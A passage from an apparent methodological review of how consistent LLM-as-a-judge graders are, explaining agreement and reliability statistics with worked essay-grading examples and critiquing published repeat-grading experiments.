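The *d*/2 argument assumes that each item has one right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this is often false. Rating criteria can have several valid interpretations, so a careful rater may consider more than one rating reasonable. They call this rating indeterminacy. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on its cultural context, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one.

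If both 7 and 8 are defensible grades for an essay, a grader that switches between them may not be making a mistake. Disagreement between two runs proves an error only when the two labels can't both be reasonable. If the runs disagree on a share *d* of items, and both labels are defensible on a share *s* of items within that, the minimum average error rate falls from *d*/2 to (*d* − *s*)/2. In the pass/fail example, if both labels are defensible in 60 of the 100 disagreements, the minimum drops from 5% to 2%. For the borderline essay, it drops from 50% to 15%, because only the runs that return a 6 are certainly wrong.

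It is hard to find out which labels are defensible because most rating tasks make people choose just one. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models how this loses information. In this model, each rater has a set of options they would endorse after careful thought. They may make a mistake when reporting it, and if the task allows only one answer, they must also choose one option from the set. Even if raters make no mistakes, researchers can't in general infer the sets from the choices. They can if the task has a separate option for each possible set, such as a "maybe" that raters always choose when both yes and no are reasonable.

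Suppose the raters and the grader all think a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. If the raters choose "not toxic" when in doubt and the grader chooses "toxic", their answers never match, even though they agree about the comment. A grader with worse judgment could score higher by resolving doubts the way the raters do. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation sometimes selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by their method, which lets raters mark every reasonable option.

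The earlier version includes a case study of online comments in which the available ratings combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose this category would also have accepted "toxic". The best of the five graders depended on that assumption. If this never happened, it was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same keep-or-remove decision as the human raters on 61% of comments. If it happened 40% of the time, it was Mistral Small, which matched the raters on every comment, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched them on only 42%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first in both cases on a standard measure of agreement with the majority label.

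Indeterminacy probably explains some of the variation in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which deliberately compared answers of similar quality. Flip rates were below 5% on knowledge and roleplay questions and tended to be higher for writing, coding and reasoning, although with only 29 questions these differences could be due to chance. Indeterminacy is less convincing as an explanation for all the flips, because coding and reasoning questions often have answers that are plainly right or wrong, and the graders could declare a tie. If two answers are equally good, a tie is arguably the right verdict, and switching between two winners is a mistake.

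Even when several grades are defensible, a grader's variation may not reflect them. The simulations in Guerdan and colleagues' earlier version assume that graders, unlike people, never make accidental errors, so all of a grader's variation in the simulations comes from the options it treats as reasonable. But as the previous section explained, some variation comes from server load and rounding. If people would defend either a 7 or an 8 for an essay, a grader might still give it a 7 and a 6 in two runs, or a 7 every time.

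Even when 7 and 8 are both defensible grades for an essay, an inconsistent grader could pass one copy and fail an identical one if the pass mark is 8. An exam board might reasonably adopt a rule for these cases, such as always giving the higher grade, so that chance doesn't decide who passes.

The attenuation formula is less affected by the objection, because it doesn't require a single right grade. Uto treats an essay's true score as its average over a whole population of raters, and noise in the grader weakens the correlation with that average whether the raters differ through carelessness or on principle. But differences on principle change what the average means, since it may be a grade that none of the raters would defend. If half of them have good reasons to give an essay a 9 and the other half have good reasons to give it a 5, its true score is 7.

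## Statistics for measuring self-consistency

Both the minimum error rate and the attenuation formula depend on how much a grader's scores vary. A repeat test measures this variation by having the grader score the same items several times.

### Running a repeat test

Every run of an item has to use the same text and settings and be a fresh call with no access to earlier grades. Response caching should be off, because a cache returns its stored answer to a repeated request and would make any grader look perfectly consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran each item three to five times at temperature zero with caching disabled.

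When a grader compares answers, their order should either stay fixed or change on purpose. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had their graders pick the best of five answers to each question. They shuffled the five once and kept that order for all 100 runs, so order couldn't add to the variation between runs. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and reported a "position flip rate", the share of items on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. This rate measures position bias rather than self-consistency.

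Some runs return no usable grade, and the researcher needs to decide before starting how to count them. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty put them all in one extra category, which counts two failed runs as agreeing, so they describe their coefficients as upper limits. The test items should resemble those the grader will be used on. Because server load can change grades, spreading calls over several days gives a more realistic measurement than making them all at once.

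Three runs are enough to compare graders across many items, but they give little information about any one item. If a grader departs from its usual verdict on an item 10% of the time, three runs will all match about 73% of the time, and ten runs about 35% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used 50 runs per question for this reason, while most earlier work had used five or fewer.

### Six essays, four runs

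Suppose a grader scores six essays out of ten, four times each, and the pass mark is 7.

| Essay | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give an item the same grade. Four runs make six pairs per essay, or 36 in all. The scores match in 16 of them (44%) and are within a point of each other in 32 (89%). The pass/fail results match in 30 (83%), because only essays C and D pass in some runs and fail in others.

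On essays C and D, one run in four departs from the most common pass/fail verdict, so the flip rate is 25%. It is zero on the other essays, and the average is 8.3%. With few runs, the flip rate is too low on close calls. If a grader is equally likely to pass or fail an item, the true flip rate is 50%, but three runs can only give zero or one third, and the average result is 25%. Exact agreement doesn't have this problem, because any two runs on such an item have a 50% chance of matching, however many runs there are.

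Entropy measures how widely an item's grades spread over the available options:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of runs that give each grade. It is zero for essay A, whose scores never change, and 1.5 bits for essay B, which received one score twice and two others once each. Entropy is useful for finding the items on which a grader is least settled, because it uses all the grades and not just the most common one. However, it ignores distance. An essay that scores 7, 7, 8 and 8 has the same entropy as one that scores 3, 3, 9 and 9. It is also too low when there are few runs, since four runs can never produce more than 2 bits.

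### Correcting for chance

Two runs can match by luck, especially when there are only two possible verdicts. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each run assigned labels at random in its own observed proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

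Runs 1 and 2 each pass three essays and agree on four of the six. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.33. Runs 1 and 3 agree on every essay, so their kappa is 1. Kappa differs this much for the same grader because each comparison uses only two runs on six essays. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found similar instability with three different graders, whose percentage agreement with one another ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across 100 replications.

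It is better to pool all the runs. Fleiss's kappa, which averages the agreement over every pair of runs, is 0.67 here. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two runs on the same essay, which here is 16.7%. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the whole table. The table holds 12 passes and 12 fails, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 12 × 12 ÷ (24 × 23), or 52.2%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167 ÷ 0.522, or 0.68. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, alpha works with any number of raters, with labels or numbers, and with missing grades, so it can still be used if a few runs fail.

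Alpha depends heavily on how the researcher defines disagreement. For the ten-point scores, it is 0.36 if any two different scores count as equally far apart and 0.87 if disagreement is the squared difference between scores. The first definition treats a 7 and an 8 as being as far apart as a 3 and a 9, which makes little sense for an ordered scale. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports the same effect for three people who rated a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Fleiss's kappa was lower than an alpha that took the order of the scores into account, because the raters often split between 1 and 2.

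### When one label dominates

If the pass mark in the example is lowered to 4, only one of the 24 scores fails, the 3 that essay F received in run 1. Exact agreement on pass/fail rises from 83% to 92%, so the grader looks more consistent, but alpha falls from 0.68 to zero.

In the table, 23 of the 24 verdicts are passes, so two verdicts drawn at random differ only 8.3% of the time. Two runs on the same essay also differ 8.3% of the time, so knowing which essay a verdict belongs to doesn't help to predict it. The same was true of the grader in the previous section that nearly always returned the same score.

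In an extreme case, one side uses only one label and kappa is zero. RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, has a standard loading program that always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A". If a grader answers "A" 95% of the time, its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 95%, which makes kappa zero. Norman and colleagues found that every grader had a kappa of zero under that program. When they randomized the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

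Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox, which *AdversaBench* (2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Some researchers respond by replacing kappa with another coefficient. PABAK assumes that chance agreement with two labels is always 50%, while Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes more common. With the pass mark at 4, PABAK is 0.83 and AC1 is 0.91. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, report both instead of kappa for their human raters. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) prefers AC1 for comparing GPT-4o's relevance judgments with people's, because kappa dropped toward zero in groups of documents where one label was common, while AC1 still varied.

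But AC1 is not a corrected version of kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance, and therefore what the coefficient estimates. In the essay example, zero is a sensible value for someone who wants to know whether to trust a fail, because none of the other three runs repeated the only fail, while the 92% is sensible for someone who wants to know how many students' results would change. Reporting raw agreement, the frequency of each label and one chance-corrected coefficient covers both uses, whereas reporting AC1 alone would hide the problem with the fail.

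### Reliability of scores

The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies the definition of reliability from the first section to a table of scores. The noise is the average variance of an essay's scores across its four runs, which is 0.444. The six averages have a variance of 3.5, but part of that is noise left over after averaging four runs, or 0.444 ÷ 4. Subtracting it leaves 3.389 for the stable differences between essays. The ICC for one run is then

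3.389 ÷ (3.389 + 0.444) = 0.88

Papers report several versions of the ICC. The one calculated above is ICC(1,1). ICC(2,1) counts differences in strictness between raters as error, and ICC(3,1) ignores them. The choice matters when the raters are different people or models. Repeated runs of one grader don't differ systematically in strictness, so the versions should nearly match, and all three round to 0.88 here. The alpha of 0.87 for squared differences is also close, because it compares almost the same quantities.

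The ICC falls when the essays are similar in quality, as reliability did for the class of near-equals in the first section. If three of the essays averaged 7 and three averaged 8, with the same noise as in the table, the ICC would drop from 0.88 to 0.30, even though the scores would agree as often as before. A low ICC alone therefore doesn't show whether the grader is noisy or the essays are similar.

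The standard error of measurement (SEM) avoids this ambiguity because it is in points. It is the standard deviation of the noise:

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

For the table, the SEM is the square root of 0.444, or 0.67 points, and it stays the same if the essays' average scores are closer together. If the noise is roughly normal, about 95% of single scores fall within 1.3 points of the essay's long-run average. But the SEM averages over items, so it can be inaccurate for individual essays. Essays A and E didn't vary at all, and the other four had a standard deviation of 0.82, so an error bar of 0.67 is too wide for A and E and too narrow for the rest.

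Each statistic leaves something out, so it helps to report more than one. For three runs of one grader, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.977, identical scores on 94% of items, and an average per-item standard deviation of 0.09.

### One run or the average of several

An ICC can also describe the average of *k* runs. Averaging divides the noise by *k*, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

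reliability of the average = *kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the reliability of one run. For the essays, a single run has a reliability of 0.88, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.97. Papers mark the second kind with a *k*, as in ICC(2,k). A reader who overlooks the letter can badly misjudge a grader that will run only once in practice.

The average of several human ratings can be much more reliable than one person's rating. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion. Three people rated each response, and the formula gives their average a reliability of about 0.74 to 0.78. Averaging adds little reliability when raters already agree closely. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation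 of 0.967 and an ICC(2,k) of 0.996, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

Krippendorff's alpha estimates the reliability of a single run, however many runs are used to calculate it. If the grader scored the six essays another 96 times, the average difference between two runs on the same essay would tend to stay the same, and so would the average difference between two scores drawn from the whole table. Alpha would be estimated more precisely but wouldn't tend to rise. Extra runs also can't make up for having too few essays. A researcher can use a bootstrap to see how uncertain a coefficient is. This involves drawing essays at random with replacement, keeping all the runs for each one, recalculating the coefficient, and repeating the process many times to see how much the result varies.

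Cronbach's alpha, an older coefficient easily confused with Krippendorff's alpha, rises with the number of runs because it estimates the reliability of their total score. It also ignores stable differences in severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha for its human essay raters for that reason, since two raters who rank essays identically but score them two points apart would still have a high Cronbach's alpha.

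The 24 essay scores have now produced a wide range of results:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement on scores | 44% |
| Exact agreement on pass/fail (pass mark 7) | 83% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as unordered labels | 0.36 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, pass/fail | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.87 |
| ICC, one run | 0.88 |
| ICC, average of four runs | 0.97 |
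| Standard error of measurement | 0.67 points |

Common thresholds are hard to apply to such results because the same grader could score above or below them depending on the statistic and the essays. *AdversaBench* gives 0.8 as the usual threshold for strong agreement on kappa, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites a convention that an ICC below 0.60 is "poor to moderate".

### Omega and item response theory

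An early proposal for measuring language-model graders used McDonald's omega. In 2024, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty treated each of their 100 runs as if it were a question on a test and estimated how strongly each one reflects a common underlying judgment. That strength is the run's loading, *λ*. With *θ* for a run's error variance, and assuming that errors in different runs are unrelated, the formula is

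ω = (Σ*λ*)² ÷ ((Σ*λ*)² + Σ*θ*)

Unlike Cronbach's alpha, omega allows some runs to be better indicators than others. This has little value for reruns of one grader, because there is no reason to expect one run to be better than another. If all the loadings are equal, omega reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula, so it describes the reliability of the runs' combined result.

This makes the published values hard to interpret. They ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures above zero, and were 1 on every benchmark at temperature zero, as they must be if the outputs are identical. If 100 equally good runs have an omega of 0.6, the reliability of a single run is only about 0.015, which would mean the runs hardly agreed. That seems unlikely, especially at a temperature of 0.25, so some other feature of the calculation probably lowered the values. One possible cause is that the verdicts were the letters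 A to E, which have no order, while loadings normally require numbers. An ICC for scores, or Krippendorff's alpha for labels, is easier to calculate and explain.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models how likely each grade is for a text of a given quality. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a version called the graded response model:

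P(grade ≥ *k*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*ₖ)))

In this formula *θ* is the text's underlying quality (not an error variance, as in omega), *b*ₖ is the quality at which the grader has a 50% chance of giving grade *k* or higher, and *a* is how sharply the grader separates texts above that point from texts below it. If a text is one unit above the threshold for a 4, it gets at least a 4 about 88% of the time when *a* is 2, but only 62% of the time when *a* is 0.5. The model therefore distinguishes severity (high thresholds) from difficulty telling texts of different quality apart (low *a*).

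Choi and colleagues gave seven models four versions of each prompt at temperature zero: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their results therefore concern robustness to small changes in the prompt, although a researcher could fit the same statistical model to reruns of identical prompts.

They report two statistics, prompt consistency and marginal reliability. For prompt consistency, they calculate how much the estimated quality of texts with the same grade varies, and compare this figure across the four wordings. They accept a relative variation of up to 10%. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept 0.7 or more. When the models graded images, marginal reliability was acceptable, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the relative variation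 between wordings was 16% to 132%, above the 10% limit.

Marginal reliability combines the grades from all four wordings, so it is a poor measure of how dependable a single call is. The statistical model also treats the four grades as independent evidence about a text, so a mistake that the grader repeats under every wording makes the estimate look more certain.

### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

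Norman and colleagues found that their 21 graders matched the human labels on MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time, but that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They conclude that a grader with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to MT-Bench's three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie), which they say make chance agreement about one third.

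A kappa of 0.48 is inconsistent with 85% agreement if chance agreement is one third. Those figures give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.78. With two balanced labels, it would be 0.70. To get 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which would require one label to account for more than 80% of the verdicts. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they make it as low as possible for a given number of labels.

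The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people called ties from raw agreement, but they don't mention excluding them from kappa. If kappa includes ties, a value of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. In the original MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes without ties and 66% with them. With the same chance agreement, the latter gives a kappa of 0.49.

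On that reading, including the ties lowers GPT-4's agreement by 19 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17. Results on RewardBench are consistent with this. Its labels include no ties, so only the correction for chance should lower agreement. The best grader's raw agreement was 0.956, which should give a kappa of about 0.91 with two balanced labels, and Norman and colleagues report 0.898.

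Their kappas may well be right for the three-way task, and their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is sound. But chance correction alone does not account for the gap of 34 to 41 points. Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if they are calculated on the same items and treat ties the same way.

### One set of replays, three results

Whether a grader passes a consistency test can also depend on the statistic used. When Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 ranking requests, consistency was 0.78 for full rankings, 0.95 for the top candidate and 0.986 for pairwise orders.

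The differences arise because two full rankings match only if all 45 pairs are in the same order. If each pair changed independently at the observed rate, only about 52% of full rankings would stay the same. The actual figure was higher because the 64 changed pairs, out of 4,500, were concentrated in 22 rankings. Chance agreement doesn't explain the differences. If all orders were equally likely, two rankings would share a top candidate 10% of the time and agree on a pair 50% of the time. Correcting for this lowers top-candidate agreement from 0.95 to 0.94 and pair agreement from 0.986 to 0.97.

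Zhu and Zhang had decided in advance to compare full rankings and require 0.99, so the grader failed. They point out that someone who chose the statistic after seeing the data could have used the other two figures to call the grader nearly stable. Even 0.986 is below 0.99, but it would have been easy to present as close enough. They recommend choosing the statistic beforehand and matching it to the conclusion. A developer who will use only the winner doesn't need identical full rankings, but one who publishes the full ranking can't rely on the 0.95.

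### Matching the statistic to the decision

Decisions based on a benchmark usually depend on an average over many items, where changes in individual scores may cancel out. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had its grader score 200 items per task ten times and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average scores. The intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

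When the right answers are known, agreement coefficients are the wrong tool for choosing a grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that the aim is then to match the truth and not another rater, and that a correction for chance agreement has no purpose. It recommends balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true positives that the grader catches and the share of true negatives that it clears, so a common label can't dominate the result. For decisions that depend on self-consistency, these statistics fit best:

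| Decision | Statistic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether identical essays will get the same result | Exact agreement on pass/fail, with borderline essays reported separately | Looks high when almost everyone passes |
| Whether to act on a rare verdict, such as a fail | Krippendorff's alpha, plus how often reruns repeat the rare verdict | Very uncertain when there are few such cases |
| Which items to send to a person | Flip rate or entropy for each item | Too low with only a few runs |
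| How large an error bar to put on one score | Standard error of measurement | Hides differences between items |
| Whether one run can rank a set of essays | ICC for one run | Falls when the essays are of similar quality |
| Whether an average of several runs can rank them | ICC for the average of *k* runs | Too optimistic if the grader will run fewer times in use |
| Which of several candidates to choose | Agreement on the top choice | Shows nothing about the lower places |
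| Whether one model beats another on a benchmark | Confidence interval for the difference in average scores | Too narrow if it covers only reruns and not the choice of items |

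## What experiments with repeated grading have found

On MT-Bench, published values of Krippendorff's alpha for a grader's agreement with itself run from 0.27 to 0.99. Researchers used different models, answers, temperatures and amounts of reasoning, which probably explains much of the range.

### Three open models

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. They used MT-Bench and SummaC, a collection of about 5,200 summaries that the grader labels as factually consistent or inconsistent with the source article.

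| Model | Alpha on SummaC | Accuracy of one run on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 70% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79% | 0.56 |

If the two SummaC labels were equally common, an alpha of 0.33 would mean two runs agree on about 66% of summaries, and 0.79 would mean about 89%. The accuracy figures are balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. Llama scored only nine points above that, which may be why its labels changed so often.

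Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried adding ten worked examples, telling the model to think step by step, and doing both, but alpha never changed by more than 0.02.

The grading criterion mattered much more. When the same models rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three models were very inconsistent on fluency. Alpha would also be low if most of the summaries were about equally fluent, so this result may not mean that fluency is harder to judge.

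### Fifty runs on closely matched answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used far more runs on far fewer items. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. In each pair, one answer came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o.

The flip rate on a typical question was well below the 13.6% average, with a median of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. In the paper's per-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 14. Each grader had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions.

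The questions with the highest flip rates were mostly different for the two graders. Only two questions were among the eight least stable for both, which is about what chance would produce, and the correlation between the graders' flip rates across all 29 questions is only about 0.1. On one math question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% and GPT-4.1-mini had none. Closeness in quality between the two answers therefore doesn't explain the flips by itself, because a pair that is nearly tied for one grader can be easy for another to rank.

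The paper also divides the questions into "easy" ones, with an average flip rate of 2.9%, and "hard" ones, with 23.6%. This split can't show that difficulty causes flips, because the paper defines difficulty by the flip rate.

The experiment randomized which answer came first, so some verdicts may have changed only because the answers had swapped places. A grader that always chose the answer in the same position would have a flip rate near 50%, so the average rate of 13.6% doesn't measure self-consistency alone. Sampling probably accounts for most of the flips, since the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature zero, and lowering the temperature wouldn't remove an effect of order.

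The paper also defines a verdict of "A" inconsistently, as whichever answer came first in one place and as GPT-4o-mini's answer in another. This affects its claim of position bias, which is based on GPT-4o-mini choosing "A" most often on 21 of the 29 questions. If "A" means the first answer, GPT-4o-mini would have chosen the first answer in all 50 runs on some questions and the second answer in all 50 runs on another. More likely, "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer, and the grader had a stable preference on those questions. In that case, the 21 questions show that GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer its own answers, not whichever answer came first.

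### Firm verdicts and nearly equal scores

The same two graders also scored each answer on its own 50 times. The average scores of the two answers to a question typically differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across all the questions, neither set of answers scored significantly higher. Yet in direct comparisons the graders usually picked a winner, and on many questions they picked the same one every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and argues that pairwise grading turns weak or nonexistent preferences into verdicts.

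That explanation fits the questions on which the verdict kept changing. It is less convincing for the questions on which all 50 verdicts matched, because a grader with no preference could have declared a tie or switched between winners. Something in the answers must have produced the stable verdict, but that could be style rather than quality.

Alternatively, the scores may have been too coarse. The answers averaged above 9 out of 10, so two answers could differ noticeably and still receive the same score. The significance test can't rule this out, because it checks whether one model's answers scored higher overall across the 29 questions. If each model gave the better answer on some questions, the differences could cancel out even if every pairwise verdict were right. Without human judgments of these answers, the study can't show whether the verdicts or the scores were closer to the truth.

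Picking a winner from separate scores can also be less stable than comparing the answers directly. Ayyagari had four graders score MT-Bench answers separately, ten times each at temperature zero, and counted the higher-scoring answer as the winner. On first-turn questions, the result changed between two runs 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the graders compared answers directly on Arena-Hard, the figures were 0.1%, 4.9%, 5.2% and 3.6%, in the same order.

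A winner based on scores depends on two separate calls, and a one-point change in either score can create or break a tie. But the MT-Bench pairs may also have been closer in quality, because Ayyagari compared ten recent models with one another on MT-Bench and with the same GPT-4 model from 2023 on Arena-Hard.

### Seventeen graders at temperature zero

Norman and colleagues found much higher consistency. They ran their graders at temperature zero and turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that had it. They report an average alpha of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench for 16 graders, though their full results list 17 graders, with averages of 0.944 and 0.913. On average, about 3% of runs on MT-Bench and about 5% on JudgeBench differed from the most common verdict.

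JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to problems in areas such as math and coding, with labels based on correctness rather than preference. Fourteen of the 17 graders were less consistent on it than on MT-Bench. GLM-5 had the largest drop, from 0.934 to 0.840. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more consistent on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Opus and Gemini each chose the correct answer more than 95% of the time, so JudgeBench may contain few close calls for them.

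Accuracy doesn't explain consistency in general. Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, was the most consistent on both benchmarks, at 0.992 and 0.979, but it matched the correct labels on JudgeBench less often than any other grader. Newer models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, scored 0.889 for consistency on MT-Bench, compared with 0.959 for GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024.

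The lowest alpha that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, 0.888, is far above the highest in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, 0.563. Temperature is an obvious explanation, since Norman and colleagues set it to zero and Haldar and Hockenmaier set it to 0.6. Results from two Llama models support this. Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.27 at a temperature of 0.6, and Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, had an alpha of 0.95 at zero. Neither model writes a long reasoning trace by default, so the teams' different handling of reasoning probably matters little in this comparison.

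But the two experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from temperature, because the teams also used different models (Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1) and different items (2,391 comparisons for Norman and colleagues, 761 for Haldar and Hockenmaier). Measuring the effect of temperature would require running one model on the same items at both settings.

### One model in four studies

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in four of these studies, all of which ran it at temperature zero. Its results show that measured consistency depends considerably on the rest of the study design.

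| What Claude Haiku 4.5 graded | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models' Arena-Hard answers, each against a 2023 GPT-4 model's | Two runs disagreed 0.13% of the time | Ayyagari |
| Answers to 80 Arena-Hard prompts from two similar Gemini models | Two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time | Ayyagari |
| MT-Bench pairs | 3.9% of runs departed from the most common verdict | Norman and colleagues |
| JudgeBench pairs | 5.6% of runs departed from the most common verdict | Norman and colleagues |
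| 100 short texts, scored from 0 to 10 | 94% received the same score in all three runs | *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* |

In Ayyagari's experiments, Haiku's verdicts changed about 20 times as often when it compared two similar models. The similarity is a plausible reason, since a recent model's answer is often easy to tell from a 2023 model's. But Ayyagari also changed how the graders returned their verdicts, from free text in the smaller experiment to a required fixed format in the larger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the same changes, and the rate at which its verdicts changed differed much less, at 6.2% to 7.6% in the smaller experiment and 4.9% in the larger one.

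Caching may explain part of the gap between Ayyagari's results and those of Norman and colleagues, who turned it off. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent it. Haiku's verdicts sometimes changed, so the platform can't have cached every response, but it may have cached some. Ayyagari therefore treats the measured rates as lower limits.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used Haiku to score how well aligned a model's sentence completions were. Haiku's reliability of 0.977 depends partly on the choice of texts, because the researchers selected about equal numbers with low, middle and high scores, which made the differences between texts large. Repeated scores did not vary at all for 94 of the 100 texts, so the average standard deviation of 0.09 comes entirely from the other six, whose standard deviations averaged about 1.5 points. If the texts' stable scores had a standard deviation of only one point,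 the same noise would have given a reliability of no more than about 0.88.

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) reports the least favorable results for Haiku. Lau tested five commercial models on real questions and answers from a company's chatbot. Each model rated relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1 in ten runs at each of two temperatures. Haiku's completeness scores varied noticeably even at temperature zero. Lau presents the results mostly in charts, so the size of the variation is hard to compare with that in the other studies.

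Completeness was the least stable of the three criteria for almost all of Lau's graders. A grader can check relevance by reading the question and answer, but to judge completeness it must also decide what a full answer would contain, and Lau's prompt gave no reference answer. Under the prompt's rules, graders also had to give zero on every criterion if the answer amounted to "I don't know". This rule may have caused some of the largest score changes. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a few answers an accuracy score of 0 in some runs and 1 in others, which would happen if it applied the rule only some of the time. Lau also reports that some outputs broke the required format and produced invalid scores, which could make a grader look less consistent than it was.

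### Scores that are reliable but rarely identical

Studies of student work often report high reliability for graders that seldom repeat a score exactly. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short science answers three times. Each score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4.

| Model | ICC, one run | Exact agreement | Average difference between runs |
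|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.935 | 36% | 0.24 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.977 | 72% | 0.10 points |
| Qianwen | 0.945 | 41% | 0.21 points |

Exact agreement is low because the average of five ratings can take many values. If one of the five changes by a point, the score moves by 0.2, which is close to the average difference between runs for GPT and Qianwen. Such small changes have little effect on the ICC because the answers varied so much in quality. GPT gave correct answers an average of 3.2 and answers unrelated to the subject an average of 0.9.

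In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two scores for the same answer typically differed by about 7.5% of the 1-to-10 range, similar to the 6% of the scale for GPT in Zhao and Li's study. But the ICCs were much lower, at 0.575 and 0.774, probably because the answers were so similar in quality.

*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports a similar pattern in handwritten exams. Three fine-tuned models marked 291 criteria in five sampled runs. Their intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were 0.79 to 0.87, but exact repeatability was only 36% to 50%. Scores typically varied by about a quarter to a third of a mark.

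Totals can be more reliable than the scores that make them up, because some of the noise in the scores cancels out when they are added. In *iRULER* (2026), which describes a tool for revising writing, GPT-4.1 scored essays five times against a rubric. Alpha was at least 0.82 for every criterion and 0.95 for the total, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 points out of 100. A teacher could reasonably rely more on the total than on small differences between the criteria.

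### What predicts consistency

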